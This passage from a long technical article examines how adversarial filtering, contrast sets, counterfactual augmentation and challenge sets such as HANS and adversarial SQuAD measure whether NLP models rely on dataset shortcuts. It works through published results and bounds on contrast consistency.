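For most items, then, BERT needed neither the context nor the word order. When the researchers repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy on endings from SWAG's language model never fell below about 75%. That model's text differed so much from human captions that the pool held too few convincing replacements. With endings written by GPT, an early OpenAI model, accuracy fell to chance. The original filtering had left an artefact that weaker models could not detect, so the low scores of 2018 did not guarantee that a later high score would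 reflect the ability being tested.

HellaSwag therefore uses GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them, and adds longer passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. When HellaSwag was released in 2019, BERT scored 47.3% on it and people scored 95.6%. A BERT model trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, partly because the filter had selected wrong endings that fooled BERT. But a model trained on HellaSwag also scored about 15 points lower on SWAG than one trained on SWAG, which suggests that each model had learned patterns specific to its training dataset.

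HellaSwag's filter did not stay effective against later models either. Llama-2 70B scored 58.5% without any context, more than BERT scored with the context in 2019.

### Removing the items that simple classifiers predict

Replacing wrong answers requires a program that can write new ones. AFLite, introduced in *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), only deletes items, so it works on existing datasets. Sakaguchi and colleagues used it on a large collection of Winograd schemas, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. Models had reached about 90% on a variant of the original schemas, and the researchers wanted to know whether common sense or artefacts explained this.

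Crowdworkers wrote the sentences, and other workers checked them, which left 53,000 usable items. AFLite then worked as follows:

1. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the items and set these aside.
2. They used the tuned model to turn each remaining item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. They trained 64 linear classifiers, which simply add up weighted numbers, on different random samples of 10,000 embeddings. Each classifier predicted the answers to the items outside its own sample.
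4. They gave each item a predictability score, the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions for it. An item with 40 correct predictions out of 50 scores 0.8.
5. They deleted the 500 most predictable items with a score of at least 0.75 and went back to step 3, stopping when fewer than 500 items reached the threshold.

Filtering left 12,282 items. It removed a sentence about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". "Loved" and "exciting" are both positive, so a model can link "them" to the balls by matching the tone of the words, without reasoning about the situation. A count of single words would hardly detect this cue, because it depends on how two parts of the sentence relate.

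RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test, and people scored 94.0%. When RoBERTa was given only the words around the gap that replaced the pronoun, it scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. But AFLite can delete one sentence of a pair and keep the other. This removes a useful safeguard, because a model that ignores the word that differs between the two sentences gets exactly one of them right when the pair is complete. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the items have no partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that slightly more than half have none and adds that many of the items are not true Winograd schemas.

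Scores on WinoGrande have since risen close to the human level. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* reports 91.2% for a fine-tuned system called UNICORN, and *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4, which was given only a few solved examples. Both systems are now old. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* attributes little of the rise to progress in commonsense reasoning. If that is right, a high score on WinoGrande does not establish common sense, and it is doubtful that the earlier low scores showed a lack of it.

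### Asking people to fool a model

For *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), crowdworkers tried to write NLI items that a model would answer wrongly. After each of three rounds, the researchers set aside a new test set and trained a new model on the enlarged data, so that the next group of workers faced a stronger model. The workers wrote against BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the other two.

The resulting data was very hard for early models. In 2020, a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI and then on each round's own training items scored 58.5%, 48.3% and 50.1% on the three rounds, compared with about a third for guessing. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, fine-tuned a range of models on SNLI and MultiNLI only. Most of them did no better than guessing on the second and third rounds, although the largest DeBERTa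 models, a newer design, did better. RoBERTa, which the workers had been trying to fool in those two rounds, scored clearly below the guessing rate, although it was far from the weakest model in the study.

### A filtered test without any cues

A model can score low on adversarially filtered data without using shortcuts. Suppose a test has 10,000 items with two possible answers each, 3% of the labels are wrong, and the data contain no shallow cues. A model does the task properly but makes random errors on 20% of the items, and the test's builder keeps only the items where the model's answer differs from the label.

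Of the 9,700 correctly labelled items, the builder keeps the 1,940 on which the model errs. Of the 300 wrongly labelled ones, the builder keeps 240, because there the model's right answer differs from the wrong label. The filtered test has 2,180 items:

| | Original test | Filtered test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong labels | 3% | 11% |
| Score of the model used as the filter | 78.2% | 0% |
| Score of an equally good model with independent errors | 78.2% | 73.4% |

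The first model scores zero by construction. The second still gets 80% of the correctly labelled items right and loses a few points only because more of the labels are wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, note that anyone could test any imperfect model on a benchmark made up entirely of its own errors.

Real models tend to share some of their errors. Suppose the second model gives the same answer as the first on a randomly chosen share *q* of the items and answers independently on the rest. Its score on the filtered test is 73.4% × (1 − *q*). If *q* = 0.5, that is about 37%, well below guessing. The score therefore depends both on how good the model is and on how closely its errors resemble the filter's.

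None of the three procedures is quite this crude. ANLI comes closest, since its workers were looking for a particular model's errors. In SWAG and HellaSwag, items were given new wrong endings, which people then checked. AFLite deletes items whose labels many simple classifiers can predict after training on other items. It doesn't use the answers of the model that researchers later test, so it seems more like a search for artefacts.

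However, these classifiers use embeddings from a model already fine-tuned on the task. If that model has correctly inferred that a hypothesis follows from its premise, its embedding will probably make the answer easy to predict, and AFLite will delete the item. It will also delete the item if the model used a cue, because predictability alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested AFLite on artificial data with planted cues. The points of two classes formed concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, and 75% of the points had extra features that gave away the class. AFLite considerably reduced the number of points with the cue. But a linear classifier could do well on these data only by using the cue, so the predictable points had to be the ones with the cue. The test confirms that AFLite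 can find a planted cue. On real data, AFLite may also delete items that models solve without such cues, and the test doesn't show how many.

### What AFLite removed from SNLI

Le Bras and colleagues also applied AFLite to SNLI, using embeddings from several models. Two of the filtered versions are especially useful to compare, one made with RoBERTa and one with ESIM, an older and weaker model:

| | Full SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with RoBERTa |
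|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 53.6% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 77.8% |

The filtered versions also have fewer training items, but this explains little of the drop in accuracy. RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on a random subset of SNLI the size of the smallest filtered version.

The second row is the best evidence that filtering removes real artefacts. AFLite uses no list of suspicious words, yet it removed much of what a model can learn from the hypothesis alone. Some cues remain, since 48.5% is well above the one-third expected by chance.

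Human scores also fall by about 10 points with the stronger filter, so part of RoBERTa's drop has another cause. These scores come from the labels that five workers gave to each item. If harder or more doubtful items affect models and people equally, they account for about a third of RoBERTa's 30-point drop. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that their method may delete items that are genuinely easy.

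Lost shortcuts could explain the rest, but comparing the two filters suggests that hypothesis cues are not the whole explanation. The ESIM filter lowered the hypothesis-only score by 18 points and RoBERTa's full score by 14. Switching to the RoBERTa filter lowered the hypothesis-only score by only 5 more points, but the full score by another 16. Most of that second fall must come from something other than cues in the hypothesis. It could come from the loss of cues that involve both sentences, as Le Bras and colleagues would expect, or from the deletion of items that RoBERTa had solved properly, and these scores can't be used to tell which.

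Doubtful labels also accumulate in real filtered data, as in the invented example. Phang and colleagues applied AFLite to the evaluation sets of SNLI and MultiNLI, where five workers had labelled each item. When the filter used a stronger model, the workers had agreed less about the items that remained. They had agreed well about the items that AFLite deleted in its first pass. Low agreement can mean that an item is hard, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which was most common. In each case, a wrong answer is weaker evidence against the model than it would be on a clear item.

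### Rankings that depend on the filter

Phang and colleagues asked whether a filtered test is equally hard for all models. They based the filter on each of 18 models in turn, then tested fully fine-tuned versions of all 18 on each filtered set. They used the two NLI datasets and two multiple-choice tests of common sense.

On the unfiltered MultiNLI set, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. If the models' errors were independent, the other models would have kept most of their scores, as the second model did in the invented example. The 18 models must therefore have shared most of their errors. Shared shortcuts would produce that pattern, and so would items that are hard for all models or have doubtful labels. On the two commonsense tests the effect was smaller, and most models stayed far above chance.

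The models' ranking changed from filter to filter. Some of this is noise, because all the scores on the hardest NLI sets lay between about 35% and 45%, so a few items could move a model several places. But noise would move models up as well as down. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full set with its rank on the set filtered with its own base model. No model rose, and nearly all except the weakest fell several places. When a builder publishes a filtered test with the score of the model used to filter it, that score is therefore unusually low.

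One result fits the shortcut explanation better. On three of the datasets, the weakest models scored slightly higher as the model used for filtering became stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models follow simple rules, and that a filter built on a weak model keeps the items on which those rules fail. A stronger model gets such items right, so a filter built on it deletes them. This is one of the explanations they offer, and they did not look for the rules.

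Bowman and Dahl object to filtered benchmarks on more general grounds, in a position paper without an experiment. They agree that the usual benchmarks are inadequate, but argue that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful test. One reason is that a model can score higher by being different from the model behind the filter, without being better. In the invented example, the second model beats the first by 73 points although the two are equally good. A research group could get part of such an advantage by training its model on different text than the filter's model was trained on.

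They also point out that a filter removes the items its model already answers correctly. If that model handles negation reliably, few items with negation will remain, and a later model that can't handle negation will lose few points for it. The filtered test then measures performance only on the remaining items, which may not represent the whole task.

Filtering does have a practical advantage, because a test full of easy items has to be very large to separate good models. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. But instead of filtering, they would prefer that test builders write harder items and check the labels more carefully. They see a place for adversarial methods in occasional competitions that compare how hard it is to write valid items that fool each of several systems, where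 no single model determines what is on the test.

### Whether training on hard items makes models more reliable

If filtering removes shortcuts, models trained on filtered data should rely on them less and do better on other test sets. Le Bras and colleagues trained one RoBERTa model on all of SNLI, one on the 182,000 items left by a milder filter, and one on a random selection of the same size. They then tested the models on HANS, a challenge set with hypotheses that reuse words from the premise but do not follow from it. On one group of these items, the model trained on filtered data scored 94.1%, compared with 88.4% for full SNLI and 56.6% for the random selection. On a harder group, the scores were 46.3%, 28.2% and 19.6%. The model trained on filtered data did best on both groups with only a third of the original data, which is good evidence that the deleted items had encouraged a shortcut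 based on shared words.

The gains were not general. On most other tests in the study the differences were small, and on items that required world knowledge the random selection did better than the filtered one, 56.4% to 53.9%.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested the method used for ANLI in a controlled experiment. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions either with a model to fool or without one, so that the two sets wouldn't differ systematically in who wrote them or when. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied collection of datasets from other domains.

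This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial items simply have fewer shortcuts, since a model that learned fewer shortcuts should do better on the varied collection too. A more likely explanation is that workers who try to fool a model write a special kind of question, and training on these questions mainly prepares a model for similar ones. The two studies may not conflict, because HANS was also designed to exploit a weakness of models. But the studies differ in task and method, and Phang and colleagues cite work in which many rounds of adversarial collection did produce better models.

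### Faults in HellaSwag's items

Filtering can also damage the items, because a procedure that selects wrong endings a model takes for real ones will also select endings that really are plausible. Zellers and colleagues noticed this with HellaSwag's video captions. Straight after filtering, people chose the official answer only 60% of the time. They had workers rate the endings, replaced the wrong ones that seemed realistic, and kept the 25,000 contexts with the highest agreement, which raised human accuracy to 94%. Without these checks, a low score on the captions would have been weak evidence about any model.

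Faults remained after the checks. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) examines HellaSwag for bad grammar, nonsensical text and answers that one can find without the context. Bad grammar in the context or the right ending makes an item harder, but in a wrong ending it can give the answer away. Nonsense in the wrong endings also makes an item too easy. In one item about a bearded man, the right ending has him pick up a razor and shave, and a wrong one has him "eating food on a ladder while still speaking", which a reader can reject without knowing anything about shaving.

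## What do contrast sets measure?

A filtered test depends on the model used to filter it. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets without using models, relying instead on experts to make small edits to test items, usually changing the right answer. An edited item keeps most of the original's wording and artefacts, so a model that relies on those artefacts should repeat its old answer and get the edited item wrong.

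One of their tasks is to decide which earlier word a prepositional phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". The editor changed only the words after "with", making the sentence "They demanded talks with great urgency", and the phrase now belongs to "demanded".

### How experts build a contrast set

Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who made a dataset also write the edits, because they know best what it should test. They list the phenomena that matter for the task, then choose items from the test set and edit them to target those phenomena. For a dataset of sentences about pairs of photographs, they changed "at least one dog" to "exactly one dog", or kept the sentence and replaced a photograph. The editors may try a few early edits on a model to decide which phenomena to focus on, but they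 should not look at a model's answers while writing the set, because that would steer them towards one model's weaknesses.

For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so an expert could write about a thousand in a week or so. Edits to prepositional phrases took 10 to 15 minutes each because few sentences allow a natural edit of this kind.

Formally, a contrast set is a sample from a local decision boundary. Around a test item *x*, this is the set of all sufficiently similar inputs *x*′, each paired with its right answer *y*′:

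{(*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < *ε*}

Here *d* measures how different two inputs are, and *ε* is the limit below which they count as close. Despite its name, the set includes every input near *x*, not only those where the right answer is about to change. Gardner and colleagues did not choose a formula for *d* and relied on the experts to judge what counts as a small change. A model's contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which it gets every item right, including the original.

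### Results on ten datasets

The researchers wrote contrast sets for ten datasets. On each they tested a model that was among the best of its time and had been trained on the dataset's ordinary training items:

| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
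| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a prepositional phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Questions that require counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions that depend on what a pronoun refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a described cause and effect to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
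| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | How long, how often or when everyday events happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Every score fell by between 4.6 points (PERSPECTRUM) and 25.7 points (DROP). The datasets differ in how they score answers and in how heavily the experts edited them, so a bigger fall on one does not mean its model was worse. All ten models are now very old, so the figures matter mainly for what they show about the method.

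To find out whether the edits had simply made the items harder, the researchers answered at least a hundred original items and their edited versions on four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Fall for people | Fall for the model |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| ROPES | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Quoref | 6.8 | 15.1 |

Greater difficulty explains almost none of the model's fall on IMDb, but it could explain nearly half of the fall on Quoref. With so few items, chance could also move the human scores by several points. The people tested were the researchers themselves. None of them answered items they had edited, but unlike ordinary readers, they all knew what sort of edits to expect.

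The three datasets with the largest falls, DROP, MC-TACO and UD English, had no human control. This matters most for DROP, where some edits added a reasoning step to the question and so probably made it harder for anybody. Other edits reversed part of a question, for example by changing "shortest" to "longest", or changed the order of events. In a sample of 100 edited items, the model scored 67.5 on questions with an added step, 53.2 on reversed questions and 47.3 on reordered events. If difficulty were the main cause of the fall, the added steps should have lowered the score most. The low score on reordered events fits a shortcut better, because DROP's original questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the paragraph. But only 25 of the 100 items reordered events, so this evidence is weak.

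### Why consistency says more than the drop

Suppose that each contrast set consists of one original and one edited item, and that a model gets a share *a* of the originals and a share *b* of the edited items right. It then fails on 1 − *a* of the originals and 1 − *b* of the edited items. If these failures never fall in the same set, the share of sets without any error is 1 − (1 − *a*) − (1 − *b*) = *a* + *b* − 1. If they overlap as much as possible, it is the smaller of *a* and *b*. Consistency *c* therefore has to lie in the range

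max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ *c* ≤ min(*a*, *b*),

and if the model slips independently on the two items, *c* = *ab*.

A fall from 80% to 60%, as in the invented example of the first section, is compatible with any consistency from 40% to 60%. Model B in that example did the task but made random errors, so its consistency would be 48%. Another model might get both items right in 40% of the sets and miss the edit in the rest, giving the same answer to both items. Because the edit changes the right answer, at most one of those two answers can be correct. If exactly one is correct in every such set, the model's consistency is 40%, the lowest possible with these scores.

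This holds generally. Let *n* be the share of sets in which the model gets both items wrong. Adding *a* and *b* counts the sets with two right answers twice and those with one right answer once, so *c* = *a* + *b* − 1 + *n*. If a task has two possible answers and the model gives the same one before and after the edit, it must get one of the two items right. Then *n* = 0, and consistency is as low as *a* and *b* allow.

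The parser (the program that worked out the prepositional phrases) comes close to this. For its 150 contrast sets the bounds are 10.7% and 46.0%, independent slips would give 29.8%, and the observed consistency was 17.3%. The original score is for the same 150 prepositions, so the published percentages can be turned back into counts:

| | Edited item right | Edited item wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
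| Original right | 26 | 71 | 97 |
| Original wrong | 43 | 10 | 53 |
| Total | 69 | 81 | 150 |

If the parser's errors on the two sentences in a set had been independent, it would have got both right in about 45 sets, and chance would rarely move that number by more than six. It got both right in 26. If it always chose between the verb and the noun, it made the same choice for both sentences in the 114 sets (76% of the total) where it got exactly one right. On the same assumption, it changed its choice in the other 36 sets and got both sentences right in 26 of them, so Gardner and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that it was almost always unable to change its choice in response to the content of the phrase. But it clearly failed to respond to the edit far more often than a parser with independent errors would have.

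A fixed preference for verbs or for nouns can't explain the result. Half of the sentences changed from verb to noun and half from noun to verb, so a parser that always chose one would have scored 50% on both the originals and the edited items. The parser's preference must have varied with the words. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues found that many of the verb–preposition pairs in the contrast sets usually occur with one particular attachment in the training data. The edits don't change the verb or the preposition, so a parser that relied on such pairs would give the same answer before and after the edit. They offer this as a possible explanation but did not check whether the parser's errors followed the pattern.

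Four other datasets also have one edited item per set:

| Dataset | Lowest possible | Independent slips | Observed | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD English | 10.7 | 29.8 | 17.3 | 46.0 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 76.0 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 85.7 |
| ROPES | 0 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 32.5 |
| MC-TACO | 0 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| IMDb | 78.0 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 84.2 |

The ROPES model lost 15.2 points and the parser 18.7, but only the parser's consistency is well below the level expected if errors were independent. The ROPES, PERSPECTRUM and MC-TACO models are slightly above that level, which suggests that their errors tended to fall in the same sets, as they would if some items were hard in both versions. These models may still have sometimes overlooked an edit, because hard items raise consistency and can offset the reduction from overlooked edits.

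The published scores in the table may not all cover the same items. IMDb's consistency is below its lower bound by slightly more than rounding can explain, so at least one of its three scores must cover slightly different reviews. For ROPES, nearly right answers counted towards consistency but not towards the other two scores, which makes its consistency look higher.

The two-item formulas do not apply to the other five datasets, because some of their sets contain several edits. Consistency also falls as sets grow, whatever the cause of the errors. A model that independently gets each item right 90% of the time gets every item right in 81% of pairs but only 59% of sets of five. In MATRES, some edits also leave the right answer unchanged, so a model that overlooks such an edit still answers correctly.

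### What a pass or a failure proves

Gardner and colleagues state that contrast sets can show that a model lacks an ability but not that it has one, because nobody can write down all the inputs close to a test item. An experiment in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) shows how many of these inputs a contrast set can leave out. They paid crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. Some workers put the praise in quotation marks to make it sarcastic, and others changed the rating, for instance from 3 stars to 8. Two workers revised each review, and the places they changed overlapped by only about 25% on average. A model that classifies one worker's version correctly could easily misclassify the other's.

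A model can also get some edited examples right without the ability they are meant to test. In one review from the IMDb contrast sets, "I was extremely tolerant" became "I was extremely amused", and "I felt quite sick by the end" became "I felt quite happy by the end". A program that only weighed positive words against negative ones would probably get both versions right. The high consistency on IMDb therefore only weakly supports the researchers' suggestion that the model had already captured the relevant phenomena fairly well.

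A failure proves more, but it shows only that the model lacks reliable mastery. The model may still have the ability and apply it unreliably, as model B does. Even the lowest possible consistency has several possible causes, because a model that has memorised the original answer also repeats it after the edit. The researcher then knows that the edit did not change the answer, but not why.

Edits also introduce new patterns. When nearly every edit changes the label, as in the film reviews, a word previously associated with positive reviews can become a cue for negative ones.

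This reversal is harmless in a test as long as the researcher scores each original item together with its edited version. If a word stays in place while the label changes, any rule based on that word alone gets exactly one of the two items right. Scoring only the edited items does not give this protection, and a model trained on them can learn the reversed pattern.

### Training on edited items

If label-changing edits to test items expose shortcuts, adding similarly edited items to the training data might stop a model from learning those shortcuts. Researchers call this counterfactual augmentation because each edited item is a version of the original with a different correct label.

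Kaushik and colleagues trained a small neural network on original film reviews. It classified 79.3% of other originals correctly, but only 55.7% of revised reviews. When they trained it on revised reviews instead, it scored 89.1% on revised reviews and 62.5% on originals. The revised reviews evidently had patterns of their own, and the patterns in each set helped the network little on the other. Training on both sets together gave 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on revised reviews. BERT's accuracy fell much less than the small network's between original and revised reviews.

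Workers also edited natural language inference items from SNLI, changing either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. One premise was "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise", and its original hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", contradicts it. A worker changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" for entailment and to "The man wears bifocals" for neutral.

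When workers edited the premise, the same hypothesis ended up with all three labels, so the hypothesis alone gives no information about the answer on those items. BERT, trained on the original pairs, lost more than 30 points on pairs with an edited premise. It did much better on all versions after training on the original and edited pairs together. A hypothesis-only network trained on the same data hardly beat guessing, so the edits had removed most of the cues in the hypotheses.

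Better results on edited items do not show that a model has become more reliable elsewhere. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa on three training sets:

- the 8,300 items from Kaushik and colleagues, of which 1,700 were originals and the rest edits of them
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI items, in five different random samples
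- the 1,700 originals alone

They then tested the models on MultiNLI, which uses the same task with other kinds of text. The model trained on edits did better than the one trained on the originals alone, but no better than the one trained on the same number of ordinary items. Huang and colleagues note that an earlier study found much the same for yes/no questions. If an edit costs as much to collect as a new item, there is no reason to prefer edits as training data.

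On one test, the model trained on the edited data did clearly worse than either of the other two models. The test added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation but leaves the right answer unchanged. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits had strengthened the association between negation and contradiction. The example with the glasses shows how that could happen, since the quickest way to remove the contradiction was to delete "no".

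A lack of variety may explain why the edits brought no gain on MultiNLI. Minimal edits repeat most of the original sentence, and the augmented set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a program to generate looser rewrites of film reviews, with larger changes and more varied language. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings it helped more than training on human-written edits. This fits the explanation, although the task was different.

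The negative result is limited to crowdworkers' edits, one fairly small model and a few thousand training items. It doesn't undermine the use of contrast sets as tests, which Huang and colleagues still recommend. A label-changing edit can reveal that a model relies on a cue even if training on many such edits would not stop the model from relying on it.

### Edits written or checked by language models

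Paying experts to write edits is expensive, but language models can now write them. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) describes contrast sets for SNLI, each with 3,000 items written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gardner and colleagues had argued against building contrast sets automatically because a program that can deliberately edit an input to change its right answer usually has to be able to do the task already. Current language models can do many of these tasks, so that objection is now somewhat weaker.

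Test items may still be selected in a way that suits the models under test. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines this risk for pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The study compares the judgments of three language models with those of human raters on about 2,000 pairs. If the models that check the pairs judge them the same way as the models tested later, the check removes pairs on which the tested models would have failed, which makes the test too easy for them. Adversarial filtering has the opposite effect, because it makes a test unusually hard for models like the one used as the filter.

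### Similar edits on models of 2025 and 2026

Two recent studies used edits that resemble those in contrast sets. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and had a language model swap a decisive word, such as "max" for "min". They repeated this up to ten times per problem, each time editing the already edited text. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then wrote programs for the edited problems, and the researchers ran these programs on the original problems' tests. A program that passes still solves the original problem, which suggests that the model overlooked or disregarded the edit.

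About 46% of the programs passed the old tests when the prompt kept the original function name, and 34% when a neutral name replaced it. This looks like over-stability in fairly recent models, but the figures are hard to interpret. A function name that describes the old problem contradicts the edited text, so a model that follows the name may not have misread the text. Some swaps may also not have changed which program was correct. A program that failed the old tests did not necessarily solve the new problem, since the models failed on roughly 8 to 15% of the problems even before any edit. Ismailov and Asanova report in their summary that the models with extended reasoning reacted less to the swaps, but the difference was only 1.6 points and not statistically significant.

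In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) scored original and edited questions together. They built 350 families, each with a simple logical question and four reformulations. One reformulation usually reverses the answer, as when "Is the ground wet?" becomes "Is the ground not wet?". The other three preserve it, for example by double negation ("Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?") or by replacing "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with its contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

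GPT-5.4-mini, without extended reasoning, got 98.9% of the original questions right but got all five questions right in only 60.3% of the families. Part of this gap is expected, because each family gives the model five chances to fail. Most of the failures came from reformulations that preserve the answer. The model got both the original and the contrapositive right in 72.4% of cases, and both the original and the double negation right in 84.6%.

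The answer-reversing edit, which is closest to a contrast set, caused much less trouble. The models Gu and Chen tested got both questions right in 92.3% to 99.1% of the pairs. A model that overlooked the "not" could have got both right only where the correct answer was "cannot be determined", because the edit leaves that answer unchanged. So on these short questions, recent models were far less likely than the parser to miss the edit.

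GPT-5.4 with a high level of reasoning has the lowest of these figures, 92.3%. It got 92.9% of the original questions right, so its figure is almost as high as it could be, and its errors on originals and edits must have fallen largely in the same pairs. On the 250 questions about "all" and "some", it answered "cannot be determined" 119 times and was wrong every time. These errors included 24 of the 50 originals, so they had little to do with the edits.

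GPT-5.4-mini's trouble with contrapositives looks like brittle generalisation. With a high level of reasoning, it got both questions right in 94.5% of pairs, up from 72.4%, so it could usually draw the inference but did not do so reliably without the extra reasoning. Part of the original gap may still be due to the contrapositive questions being harder, since they take an additional step and stacked negations confuse people too. Gu and Chen did not test people on the questions. They also generated every question from templates, so the results may not carry over to ordinary text.

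## Can a model's errors reveal which shortcut it uses?

A contrast set can show that a model missed an edit, but not which cue it followed. To find out, a researcher can guess the cue and write a challenge set in which that cue leads to a particular wrong answer. The researcher then checks how often the model gives that wrong answer, as well as its overall score.

A predicted pattern of errors is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in score because fewer explanations fit it. Odd wording, longer text and faulty labels can all lower a score, and the two models invented in the first section had identical drops for different reasons. Few of these causes would also lead a model to a particular wrong answer that the researcher named in advance. A match with the prediction is stronger evidence when more wrong answers were available. A paragraph of 120 words contains 590 stretches of one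 to five words, and if a model may answer with any of them, its errors will rarely match the prediction by chance. If a task has only two possible answers, each item has only one wrong answer, so the researcher has to compare errors on items where the cue is right with errors on items where it is wrong, as with the two invented models.

### A sentence that resembles the answer

Jia and Liang wanted to know whether reading-comprehension models did much more than look for a phrase of the right type near words from the question. They used SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a stretch of the paragraph. For each question they produced a distracting sentence in four steps:

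1. A program changed some of the question's words to opposites or to similar names and numbers. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. It picked a fake answer of the same type as the right one, here "Central Park".
3. It combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
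4. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that contradicted the right answer.

The researchers tried up to five such sentences on each model and kept the one that lowered its score the most. The average F1 score of sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People lost 13 points under the same procedure, compared with about three with a single random sentence. But keeping the worst of several attempts lowers anyone's score, because people occasionally make mistakes.

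The location of a model's errors is more informative than the drop in its performance. Jia and Liang looked at questions that four of the models had answered correctly before they added a sentence to the paragraph. When a model then gave a wrong answer, that answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. When people answered wrongly, their answer came from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time. If the models had failed just because the paragraph was longer, their wrong answers would have come from all over the text.

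A model that relies on word matching should also still answer correctly when the original paragraph closely matches the question, or when the added sentence matches it poorly. Both predictions held for an ensemble of BiDAF models (several copies working together). Among the questions the ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. The program always changed at least one word of the question, so a short question has less in common with its distracting sentence. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the successes and 11.8% of the failures.

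Word matching is only part of the explanation. In another test, the researchers added ten words of gibberish, chosen by a program that tried many combinations on the model. The average score of four models fell to 6.7 when the program could use words from the question, and to 46.1 when it could use only common English words. Much of this damage was specific to one model. A single copy of BiDAF scored 57.1 with gibberish tuned to another model, Match-LSTM, but 4.8 with gibberish tuned to that copy. This kind of search finds one model's weak spots, which may not be shortcuts that other models share. Later researchers returned to meaningful distractions, for example by adding irrelevant clauses to mathematics problems.

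### Three rules for entailment

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, applied the same reasoning to natural language inference. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI had learned to answer "entailment" by one or more of three rules, and wrote the challenge set HANS to test this:

| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts |
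|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

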